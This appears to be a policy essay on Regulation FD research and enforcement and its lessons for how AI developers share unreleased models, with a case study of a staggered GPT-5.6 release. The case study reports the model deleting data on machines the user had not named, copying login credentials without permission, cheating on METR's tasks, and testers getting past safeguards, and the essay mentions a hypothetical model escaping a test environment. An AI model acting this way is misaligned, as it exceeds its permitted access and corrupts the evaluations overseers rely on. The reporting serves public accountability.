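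The stronger complaint is that a vague notice can move prices further than the facts justify. Prince said enough to frighten investors but too little for them to judge the danger. Landymore reports that shares in Cloudflare, which sells protection against this kind of threat, rose 15% on 3 December. Prince may have been sincere, and the companies' haste suggests that the threat is real. But a recipient whose business benefits from alarm should not decide how much the public hears.

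Developers and officials can reduce this problem by agreeing on a public text before they brief private companies, and by requiring those companies to say nothing publicly beyond it until a stated date. They should publish the text as soon as they brief the first company. Bitcoin trades day and night, so they cannot wait for the market to close, as listed companies often do before reporting earnings.

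## Checking and enforcing: what 25 years of Regulation FD show

A developer that publishes an agreed text when it gives its first private briefing follows a partial version of equal timing. Listed companies have had to follow the full version under Regulation FD since October 2000, and researchers have studied whether the rule helped ordinary investors and whether companies obeyed it.

### What changed after October 2000

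Outsiders cannot hear a company's private calls with analysts, so researchers use share prices to infer what managers said. If analysts' reports moved prices less after the rule took effect, analysts probably had less private news to pass on. Gintschel and Markov (2002), in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD*, applied this reasoning to forecasts and recommendations issued between 23 October 1999 and 23 October 2001, a year on each side of the rule's start. On average, the price movement that came with these reports fell by 32% after the rule began. The size of the fall depended on features of the brokerage and the company that had been associated with selective disclosure before the rule, which makes a coincidence less likely.

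However, technology shares also collapsed in those two years, and the economy entered a recession. American exchanges also stopped quoting prices in sixteenths of a dollar, and by April 2001 they quoted all shares in cents. Decimal pricing reduces measured price movements even when there is no news. Under the old system, a share might trade at $20 when someone sold it and at $20.0625 when someone bought it, so its price seemed to move by 0.31% as sellers and buyers took turns. With a gap of two cents, the price would seem to move by only 0.1%. A researcher who compared 1999 with 2001 could easily attribute the difference to the rule.

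Some critics had predicted more volatile prices, because bad news would now arrive all at once instead of gradually through analysts. Heflin and Subramanyam (2002), in *Stock Return Volatility Before and After Regulation FD*, found that prices did swing more in the last quarter of 2000 than a year earlier, but doubted that the rule was the cause. Days with extreme price moves had not become a larger share of all trading days. Prices moved more when companies warned about coming results and less when they announced the results themselves, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Bailey, Li and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation fair disclosure and earnings information*, allowed for decimal pricing and found no significant change in volatility around earnings releases. Trading volume rose, apparently because investors disagreed more about what the news meant, and analysts' forecasts differed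 more from one another.

*A Re-examination of Information Flow in Financial Markets* controls for the crash by comparing American shares with American depositary receipts (ADRs), which are U.S.-traded shares of foreign companies. These companies are exempt from Regulation FD, but their ADRs traded through the same market conditions. Volatility rose for American shares in the rule's first quarter and did not change for ADRs, so the rule probably caused the rise that Heflin and Subramanyam attributed to something else, though the effect soon disappeared.

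In a 2003 study of the rule's early months, Frank Heflin, K. R. Subramanyam and Yuan Zhang examined more than volatility. After the rule took effect, share prices before an earnings announcement were closer to where they settled afterwards, so the announcement surprised investors less. Companies also voluntarily published many more forecasts. Unlike Bailey and colleagues, Heflin and colleagues found no reliable change in how much analysts' forecasts differed.

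The best evidence that ordinary investors gained comes from trading costs. A dealer who suspects that some customers have private news widens the gap between his buying and selling prices, and all his customers pay for it. Eleswarapu, Thompson and Venkataraman (2003) found in *The Impact of Regulation Fair Disclosure* that the part of trading costs that reflects this suspicion fell around earnings announcements after the regulation took effect, most of all for smaller companies and rarely traded shares. The total flow of information to the market stayed about the same.

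These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Analysts can lose their private news and disagree more as a result, even as small investors pay less to trade. The results do conflict on analysts' forecasts, but the recession explains much of the difference. Forecasts got worse after October 2000, but the rule has no clear effect on accuracy once researchers allow for how bad the unexpected news was. None of these studies measured investors' confidence, the SEC's first reason for adopting the rule.

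### Small companies and silence

Lower trading costs did not necessarily leave small companies better off. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, information, and the cost of capital*, found that analysts shifted their attention after the rule and that small companies then faced a higher cost of capital, the return investors demand. Other sources of information did not make up for the loss of private disclosure. The small companies had an average market value of $71 million, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Enhanced Stock Disclosure Rules Have Raised Costs for Small Firms*. For a company that size, each additional percentage point would cost about $710,000 a year.

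A plausible reason is that private news had been part of an analyst's reward for following a company that few people trade, and without it the analyst has less reason to follow one. *Who is Afraid of Reg FD?* reports that analysts' forecasts also spread further apart after the rule, and more so for small firms. A small company's shares could therefore become cheaper to trade even as fewer people studied the company.

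The objection that most worried the SEC in 2000 was that executives would stop talking. Wang (2007), in *Private earnings guidance and its implications for disclosure regulation*, tested this by tracking companies that had probably relied on private forecasts to analysts. Policymakers had hoped these companies would make the same forecasts in public, but roughly half stopped forecasting altogether, and investors and analysts were significantly less well informed about those companies afterwards. The companies that switched to public forecasts mostly avoided this decline.

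Companies were more likely to go silent if publishing would have helped their competitors, and if outsiders already knew a fair amount about them. The rule may not explain all of the silence, because Wang had to infer which companies had been giving private forecasts, and companies also tend to stop forecasting when business is bad, as it was for many in 2001. Still, the overall increase in public forecasts that Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang found can mislead, because many of the companies that the SEC most wanted to reach gave none.

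### The case for selling a head start

The law professors Kevin Haeberle and Todd Henderson doubt that equal timing protects small investors at all. In *Information-Dissemination Law* (2016), they argue that the rule has two opposite effects. When favoured traders had news days ahead, anyone who traded in those days ran a slight risk of dealing with one of them, and the rule removes most of that risk. But in the seconds after a simultaneous announcement, professionals with fast computers act before anyone else can read the news, and an ordinary order that arrives then will probably lose money.

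Suppose 10,000 small orders arrive during a week of selective disclosure, one in 100 meets a better-informed trader, and each of those loses $30. The total loss is $3,000. Under simultaneous release, perhaps 50 orders arrive in the dangerous seconds after the news comes out and 40 of them lose $30, for a total of $1,200, so the rule helps. If only one order in 500 had met an informed trader during the week, the loss would have been $600 and the rule would have done harm. Haeberle and Henderson note that nobody had measured the real quantities. In the Abercrombie affair, the loss was substantial.

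Haeberle and Henderson's remedy is to let companies sell early access openly. In a post for CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Making a Market for Corporate Disclosure* (2017), they imagine a company that will publish news at 1 p.m. and sells it from 11 a.m. to anyone who pays the market price. Because companies would earn money from information, they would produce more of it. They explain elsewhere that companies would also have to give notice that a release was coming, so ordinary investors could stay out of the market until the release was over.

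From 2007 to June 2013, a small group of high-speed traders paid to receive the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment two seconds before its wider release. Hu, Pan and Wang (2017), in *Early peek advantage?*, found that trading clustered in those two seconds and that prices adjusted to the news in less than 200 milliseconds, so everyone who traded later got prices that already reflected the index. Thomson Reuters, which distributed the index, agreed in July 2013 to stop the early release, according to Marketplace's *Reuters ends early access to consumer data* (2013). New York's attorney general had been campaigning against such arrangements, calling them "Insider Trading 2.0".

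Even when prices adjust quickly, other traders can lose money to those who get the news early. *Tiered Information Disclosure* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied individual Nasdaq shares and found that those who traded on the early index made substantial profits. The traders on the other side bore the losses, and dealers who expect such losses charge all their customers more. Prices may also adjust this fast only to a single number that a computer can act on instantly. *How Quickly Do Markets Learn?* (Jackson, Jiang and Mitts) examined an episode in which the SEC itself sent companies' filings to a small group of investors before the public could see them. It took minutes for those investors' trades to bring the news into the price, and the longer their lead, the more of the news the price reflected.

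Before 2000, some traders also paid financial media to see company press releases early. Rice Business' *When the SEC Gave Wall Street a 15-Minute Edge* describes how this moved prices long before ordinary investors saw the news. Bengtzen (2017) reports that selected investors still spend billions of dollars on private access to managers. Bengtzen proposes that the SEC let companies continue to tell some people first, but treat these selective disclosures as transactions in the company's property and require the company to make them public.

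The case for payment applies poorly to AI models. An early trader passes on news unintentionally because his trades move the public price, but a bank that uses a model early passes on nothing unless it publishes the flaws it finds or supplies patches to others. An auction would also give access to whoever could profit most, so a bank would outbid a rural hospital. Haeberle and Henderson's requirement of advance notice applies much better, because outsiders who know a program is under way can at least ask how to join it and can plan for its end.

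### What happened when the SEC lost

Only the SEC can enforce Regulation FD, and it has to prove a knowing or reckless breach. The SEC limited the consequences further when it adopted the rule. For example, a company that breaks it keeps the right to use a shorter registration form when it sells new securities.

The early cases ended in settlements. *The Effect of Corporate Disclosure Regulation on Managers’ Private Communications* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2022) describes two of them. In October 2001 the chief executive of Siebel Systems, a software company, said publicly that business would stay tough for the rest of the year. Less than three weeks later he told nearly 200 people at an invitation-only conference that customers were returning to normal. In 2003 the SEC penalised the drug maker Schering-Plough, whose chief executive had conveyed bad news to investors "through a combination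 of spoken language, tone, emphasis, and demeanor". Schering-Plough's shares fell by more than 17%.

The SEC then sued Siebel again. On 30 April 2003, Siebel's finance chief, Kenneth Goldman, met one investment firm privately and attended a dinner for selected investors. The SEC said he had described the company's prospects much more warmly than the company had in public. Two of the firm's managers ordered 114,200 shares straight after hearing him, and the share price rose 8%. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case in September 2005, holding that Goldman's remarks were equivalent in substance to what Siebel had already published and that a company need not repeat its public statements word for word. A jump in the share price is relevant to whether news was important, but cannot prove it alone.

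*Managers’ Private Communications with Analysts* (Ali, Durney and colleagues, 2025) uses the ruling to examine how much the threat of enforcement had mattered. It measures how far analysts' reports moved share prices in the year before and the year after the ruling, much as Gintschel and Markov had done for the rule itself. The earlier version of the study gives the sample as 3,065 companies. After the ruling, the daily price movement that came with analysts' reports grew by 0.09 percentage points, about an eighth of the 0.76-point movement that came with companies' own announcements.

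The researchers repeated the comparison around two dates on which nothing had happened and found no change. They also found no significant increase for ADRs. Prices moved more when the analyst mentioned a recent meeting with managers, and the additional information tended to be good news. Managers have a reason to keep optimism private because shareholders can sue over public optimism that turns out to be wrong.

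The effect lasted about four years. During that time the SEC brought one such case, in 2007, and chose to bring it as an administrative proceeding rather than in federal court. In September 2009 it brought a case against the finance chief of American Commercial Lines, a barge company, and two more followed in 2010. The additional price movement then faded. A financial crisis and other changes also occurred between 2005 and 2009, so the link to enforcement is weaker for the fading than for the original rise.

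Some of the additional information may have been lawful. In the 2022 version, the increase was smaller for inexperienced analysts, who are less able to assemble minor facts into a forecast. The researchers also surveyed securities lawyers, and the 60 who gave usable answers thought that after the ruling managers had relaxed their tone and body language more than their limits on which facts they would state. If so, the SEC's defeat may have brought back some of the harmless conversation that critics of the rule regretted losing, along with some that the SEC had meant to stop.

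Detecting violations is still the weak part of enforcement. The average investor-relations officer takes part in more than 230 private meetings a year, according to research that the 2022 version cites. If each of the 3,065 companies had one such officer, that would come to about 700,000 meetings a year, most of them without a transcript.

### From AT&T to DraftKings

The SEC built its Regulation FD case against AT&T from the company's own records. It alleged that in March and April 2016 AT&T learned that its revenue would miss analysts' forecasts because fewer customers were replacing their phones. Three investor-relations employees then called analysts at about 20 firms, and the forecasts fell to just below the revenue AT&T later announced. AT&T's internal training material had listed smartphone sales as generally important information. The SEC sued in 2021. AT&T argued that the information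 was neither important nor secret, but in September 2022 a federal judge declined to decide the case without a trial. AT&T settled that December for $6.25 million, the largest penalty ever under the rule, and the three employees paid $25,000 each. None of them admitted or denied the charge.

AT&T's revenue that year was about $120 billion, so the penalty was less than half an hour of sales. The years of litigation and the naming of individual staff were probably the greater deterrent.

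The SEC has also rewarded companies that act quickly. In 2011 an investor-relations executive at the solar-panel maker First Solar told analysts and investors in private calls that the company would probably not get a large government loan guarantee. First Solar published the news the next morning and reported the matter to the SEC, which charged the executive but not the company.

DraftKings, a betting company, instead waited seven days to give everyone the news after a selective disclosure in July 2023. Its public-relations firm had posted on the chief executive's personal X and LinkedIn accounts that the company was still seeing strong growth in its existing states. DraftKings had the posts taken down within the hour but didn't share the information with all investors until its earnings report. It paid $200,000 in September 2024. Anyone could have read the posts, but DraftKings had not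 told investors to look there, which is the condition the SEC set after the Netflix case. An AI developer that deletes an unplanned disclosure must also decide whether to publish the information to everyone right away, since deleting it doesn't inform the people who missed it.

### The SEC's reforms of 2026

Regulation FD is not among the SEC's announced targets for reform, but the other changes would increase reliance on it. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) lists a move from quarterly to half-yearly reports and fewer compulsory disclosures. By summer, the SEC had formally proposed the move to half-yearly reports. More than 120 people and organisations commented in the first week, most of them against it, according to InvestmentNews' *WallStreetBets takes on the SEC*. Governance Intelligence reported that members of a large Reddit forum for amateur traders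 told the SEC the change would hurt small investors most.

They have a point about selective disclosure. A large company must now report its results for January to March by about 10 May. With half-yearly reports, it could withhold them until August. During those three extra months, managers would know figures that outsiders did not, and could hint at them in any private meeting. Many companies would probably still publish quarterly results voluntarily.

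The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, also wants less clutter in company reports. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, he favours a "materiality overlay", which would let a company leave out required information that is not important to investors. He ties importance strictly to financial returns. Under this approach, a listed AI developer could leave a model's escape from a test environment out of its annual report if it concluded that the escape would not affect its profits. It could also describe the escape privately to a fund manager, because Regulation FD covers only news that is important to investors.

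### A strict rule for AI briefings

Most early sharing with the US government is voluntary, so developers could comply with a strict rule of equal timing by telling the government less.

Suppose a developer finds 20 ways around its safeguards in a year, reports them all to a safety institute and publishes each one after fixing it. Under strict equal timing, it might publish ten immediately and keep the other ten to itself, as roughly half of the companies in Wang's study did. Attackers would then learn of the first ten before they were fixed, and the institute would never learn of the rest.

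Wang's proportion cannot be used to predict how AI developers would respond. Silence is more likely in AI because test results can show competitors what a model does well, but less likely, on Wang's evidence, because outsiders know little about unreleased models. Silence would also do more damage in AI. A company that stopped forecasting its earnings still had to publish them a few weeks later, whereas a weakness that a developer tells nobody about may never appear in any report. Equal timing would do less harm where the law already requires a report, as the EU does for serious incidents, because the developer would have to report anyway. It could still stop volunteering anything beyond the minimum.

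A milder rule would let developers brief anyone they choose if they record each briefing and disclose by a fixed date that it took place. They would also have to set an end date for every head start and bar recipients from trading on what they learn. A developer that complied would give up little by talking to a government, so it would have little reason to stop doing so.

### Who could enforce a milder rule

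| Enforcer | Best at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Deliberate concealment, since it can demand emails and question staff | Most ordinary breaches, because cases are slow and few |
| Independent auditor | Briefings that the developer failed to record | Conversations that left no trace |
| Published log | Late notices and head starts that overrun | Anything the developer left out |
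| Contract | Misuse by a recipient | Breaches by the developer itself |

The Siebel ruling shows the risk of asking a regulator to prove that one set of words meant more than another. A rule for AI briefings should depend on facts that are harder to dispute, such as whether and when the developer gave an outside organisation access to an unreleased model. The duty to record a briefing would then apply whether or not anyone thought it important. Trivial entries would be a limited nuisance if the duty covered only arranged briefings and access, not chance remarks.

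Heavy penalties could still require proof of knowledge or recklessness, as under Regulation FD. A late or missing entry could bring a small fixed fine regardless of motive, and a developer that reported its own mistake, as First Solar did, could pay nothing.

Choosing a regulator is harder in AI than in securities because the government is also a recipient. Federal officials get models early and reportedly approve the partners, so they would be checking a process they had taken part in. An enforcer can also break the principle of equal timing by accident, as the SEC did when it released filings early. A state attorney general would be more independent, but may struggle to obtain federal records. California's already has the sole power to enforce that state's AI transparency law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An inspector general, who investigates an agency from within,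 could examine the government's role.

An auditor can work faster, provided that the sample comes from records other than the developer's log. Suppose a developer gave 60 briefings and left three out of its log. An auditor who samples the log will never find them. If the auditor instead picks 20 of the 60 briefings at random from calendars, emails and access records and checks each against the log, the chance of finding at least one omission is 71%. The developer normally pays the auditor and can hire a more agreeable one next year, so another body should approve any change of auditor.

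Publishing the log lets recipients do some of the checking, since each knows when its own access began. A bank that sees the wrong date could report it, although it may hesitate to embarrass a supplier. The public could check more if governments published their own lists of briefings received, with the same delay, because two lists kept by different people are much harder to falsify than one.

Contracts allow the quickest penalty, because a developer can cut off a partner's access the same day. They do little to restrain the developer, which will not enforce them against itself. A contract could give a safety institute or a consumer body the right to enforce the developer's promises, such as the date a partner's exclusive access ends. Developers would be reluctant to agree to this, and might do so only if a government made it a condition of its contracts with them.

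An auditor with a published log would probably catch most breaches, and a regulator could pursue the few that look deliberate. The log has to come first because both need a record to check the developer's conduct against.

### Measuring whether it works

The studies of Regulation FD suffered because nobody had planned for them. The rule started on the same day for every company it covered, in the middle of a market crash and a change in how exchanges quoted prices. A government that adopts a rule for AI briefings can avoid this by collecting a year of records beforehand and then phasing the rule in, starting with half of the developers, chosen by lot. The other half would serve as a comparison group, as the ADRs did for Regulation FD. With fewer than a dozen leading developers, the groups would be tiny, so each developer's own record from before the rule would be just as important.

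The first measurement to watch is the number of weaknesses and incidents that developers report to safety institutes for each model they release. A sharp fall after the rule begins, without a similar fall among developers still waiting for it, would suggest that developers are withholding information. Reports could also fall because models have become safer, so institutes should record how many weaknesses they find that the developer had not reported. If that number rises as reports fall, withholding is the more likely reason.

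Comparing a developer's log of government briefings with the government's own list gives an estimate of how many briefings both leave out. Suppose the log has 40 briefings, the government's list has 30, and 24 appear on both. The developer recorded 24 of the government's 30, or 80%, so its 40 entries are probably about 80% of the true total, which would be 50. The two lists together contain 46 different briefings, so about four are missing from both. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if the two sides agree to omit the same briefings.

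Other measurements come from the log, such as how many head starts ended on the promised day. Choosing some of the partners by lottery would show whether the head start was useful.

Share prices will help least in detecting leaks. Researchers found the leaks of British statistics because those figures appear every month and move a single exchange rate. Suppose a security company's shares typically move 2.5% in a day for reasons unrelated to the overall market. With ten model launches, researchers could distinguish a leak from chance only if it moved the shares by at least about 1.6% on average. To detect an average move of 0.5%, they would need about 100 launches, and by then the models and the rule would probably have changed.

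## One release judged from start to finish: GPT-5.6

The most capable AI models come out too rarely for statistics to show much, so an assessor has to learn from individual cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a useful one because the company announced on launch day that officials had asked for a staggered release. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. Sol is the strongest, and Terra and Luna are cheaper.

### The sequence

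*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its own models on 12 June. After officials previewed the model's abilities, the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. On 24 June Sam Altman discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The public learned of the request from the press on 25 June.

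OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 companies the next day. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI had agreed to it because it thought this was the best route to a broad release within weeks. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The partners therefore got their head start because of the government's request.

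On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and late that night OpenAI announced that it would release the models on 9 July. *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on the company's developer forum, gives the release time as 10 a.m. Pacific.

OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leaders, according to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*. A White House official disputed the phrase, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that any testing was voluntary. Critics had already been calling the government's approach licensing. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who saw "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who complained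 of an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace the current approach with an explicit, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

The official is right that the government used no legal power against OpenAI, but the critics describe the effect better, because OpenAI gave up a launch planned for that day and announced a new date only after officials were satisfied. A formal licence might have served OpenAI better, because it would have come with written conditions and a way to appeal.

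### The head starts

At least one tester had a longer lead than the approved partners. Pietro Schirano, who runs the start-up MagicPath AI, wrote in early July that he had been testing the model "for months", according to Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026). If he meant at least two months, he had some version of it by early May. The table uses the latest starting date that fits the evidence, so most of its figures are minimums.

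| Recipient | What it received | From | Lead over the announcement, 26 June | Lead over general release, 9 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early ("alpha") testers | Use of a version of the model | Early May or before | 7 weeks or more | 2 months or more |
| Government officials | Plans, then a preview of the model's abilities | 12 June or before | 14 days or more | 27 days or more |
| Government testers | Use of the model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
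| Outside evaluators | Use, including less restricted versions | Before 26 June | Unknown | More than 13 days |
| First 20 or so partners | Use of the model | 26 June | None | 13 days |
| Partners added the following week, if OpenAI kept to its plan | Use of the model | 29 June to 3 July | None | 6 to 10 days |

The government's figure measures how long officials had known about the model. They may have started using it weeks later, so the figure doesn't show how much time the testers had.

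Some advantages lasted beyond 9 July. OpenAI planned to limit the most sensitive cyber and biological abilities to vetted users after general release, and it set no end date for this limit.

### What OpenAI shared

OpenAI gave its recipients different things. Officials got plans and a preview, and CAISI later tested the models while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, received the final version of Sol and a "railfree" one, which appears to have had fewer built-in restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI told it about incidents during internal use. Partners got the models through OpenAI's programming interface, its coding product Codex, or both. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a DeepLearning.AI article, approved organisations could also get versions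 with relaxed safeguards.

OpenAI did well to disclose that officials had seen the model first and that outsiders had tested it. But it did not announce when the officials, evaluators or alpha testers began, and the alpha testers' head start became public mainly because some of them boasted about it.

### Whether it mattered

The model's cyber abilities were important enough that it mattered who learned about them first, though OpenAI's published tests are less alarming than the government's response suggests. Axios' source said officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support this. On a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into attacks, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text.

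The difference between Sol and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released, is smaller. Irregular, a security company, gave both models problems that required them to find and exploit unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved 19 of 197 and GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 205, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Sol found serious flaws in widely used systems, but GPT-5.5 had also found the most serious of these. In OpenAI's own tests against hardened software, including browsers, Sol got further with one flaw than GPT-5.5 had, but never produced a complete working attack.

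A hospital's head of security would want to know all this, but it is a weak reason to limit the model to 20 companies, because attackers could already use a model that did nearly as well on Irregular's tests. CAISI may have found something worse, but the system card contains no government findings. It names four outside evaluators (SecureBio, Irregular, METR and Apollo Research), none of them a government body.

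The test for investors gives a different result. Regulation FD did not cover OpenAI, but anyone who knew the release date early could have profited by betting on it in prediction markets. People in the company and the government knew of the 7 July clearance before OpenAI announced the date that night. Without a list of who knew, outsiders cannot check whether any of those people placed a bet.

### Who could profit

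Nearly every private recipient could use its early access commercially. The preview was open only to organisations with an account representative at OpenAI, so the partners were customers, and they could build products on a model that their competitors could not buy. The alpha testers had the same opportunity for longer.

Two of OpenAI's suppliers, Amazon and the chip company Cerebras, must have known something about the launch beforehand, since neither could have prepared for it in a day. Partners could reach the models through Amazon's Bedrock service, according to Quartz (2026), and Amazon also backs OpenAI's rival Anthropic. OpenAI announced on 26 June that Sol would run on Cerebras hardware in July.

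The government may also have had commercial interests that conflicted with its role as overseer. Press reports had claimed that OpenAI proposed giving the United States a 5% stake in the company. Altman appeared to dispute them, saying they contained "a lot of inaccuracies", but Smillie does not report him saying which parts were wrong. If officials were discussing a stake while reviewing the model, they had a financial reason to want it to sell. They were also deciding when Anthropic could resume selling Fable 5, and it did so days before GPT-5.6 came out. There is no evidence that commercial interests influenced either decision, but the public lacks the information to rule it out, such as a record of who took part in the reviews and what else they were negotiating.

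### Whether the head start served defence

The 13-day preview probably did little for defenders. In Anthropic's experience, a serious flaw takes 14 days to fix on average, and in the hypothetical race between a software maker and an attacker, 13 days would have left about 90% of users unpatched when attacks began. According to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, membership of Trusted Access for Cyber, its existing programme for vetted security professionals, did not give access to the preview. Some of the unnamed partners may have been defending important systems, but there is no public list of what they fixed in that time.

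OpenAI gave a different reason for the preview, saying it wanted more time to test its safeguards and to learn whether they interfered with legitimate work. Testers had already found weaknesses. OpenAI reported that its best general-purpose method for getting past the safeguards succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after fixes. Human testers were to continue for two more weeks after 26 June. Altman later said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he did not describe them.

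If those changes made the model safer, everyone gained something from the wait, which would justify delaying the general release. But that does not explain why 20 customers should have the model in the meantime. OpenAI did need some ordinary users to find out whether the safeguards blocked honest requests. Security professionals would have been the best choice for this, because their requests look most like an attacker's.

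### How OpenAI chose and bound the partners

The choice of partners is the weakest part of the release. OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan. OpenAI said publicly that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Altman reportedly told his staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the government approved each name.

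OpenAI contacted the organisations it had selected, and there was no application form or waiting list. On the developer forum, one person asked how to get early access "without being a f500 [one of the 500 largest American companies] or famous person". Another user replied with a link to the help page, which gave no way to get access. Companies that had been testing the model were not guaranteed a place either. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, wrote that his company had lost access at some point, though he did not say whether the preview was the cause.

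Some of the controls were sensible. OpenAI tied each approval to a particular account, which is more precise than approving a whole company, and approval for one product did not cover the other. But the conditions of use were in each partner's private agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether partners had to keep logs, or whether anything stopped them from trading on what they learned or using the model against competitors.

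### What the public learned, and when

OpenAI did best here. It published the system card on the day the partners got access, so everyone could read about the model's abilities and faults at the same time. OpenAI disclosed even embarrassing faults, including that Sol had deleted data on virtual machines the user had not named and had copied login credentials between machines without permission.

METR published its own report the same day. It tried to estimate the length of the tasks Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a human. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted Sol's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, so METR trusted neither figure. Sol had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same method.

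METR also disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for the text. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on unpublished information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight".

| Public on 26 June | Not public on 26 June |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's test results and those of four outside evaluators | The government testers' findings |
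| That officials had seen the model and asked for a limited launch | The date of the first briefing |
| That a "small group" had access | The partners' names and the criteria for choosing them |
| That general release should follow "in the coming weeks" | A date by which the preview would end |

OpenAI said it had withheld details of its safeguards that could help attackers. It did not give that reason for holding back an "expanded suite" of results until general release. Until then, partners could run any test they liked, but everyone else had to rely on the results OpenAI had chosen to publish.

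The public also got a vaguer date than the staff did. Altman's memo to staff said he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", which turned out to be accurate. The public knew this estimate only because The Information reported on the memo.

### The smallest changes

OpenAI and the government could have come much closer to the spirit of Regulation FD without releasing the model a day earlier. Four of the changes would have fitted into the announcement of 26 June:

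1. The date of the first government briefing, the agencies involved, and the dates when evaluators and alpha testers began.
2. The kinds of organisation in the preview and the criteria for choosing them.
3. A last day for the partners' exclusive access, such as 10 July, which OpenAI could extend only by publishing a reason.
4. A promise by every recipient not to trade or bet on what it had learned.

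The fifth would have come on 9 July, in a paragraph from CAISI on what it had tested and what kind of changes had followed. An attacker could not have learned how to do anything from any of this.

A security company left out of the preview could fairly reply that none of it would have helped. It would have known why it was waiting and for how long, but its competitors would still have had the model for 13 days. Regulation FD requires a company to treat outsiders equally, and explaining unequal treatment does not meet that requirement. Without an earlier release, OpenAI could have treated its customers equally only by cancelling the preview and letting them all start on 9 July.

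That would have deprived OpenAI of feedback on the safeguards and the partners of two weeks of use. If some of them were repairing software that millions of people rely on, the public would have been worse off too. Whether equal timing would have been better depends on what the 20 partners did with those 13 days. The five changes would not have revealed that, but a sixth would have if it had each partner publish a short report after the preview on what it had repaired.
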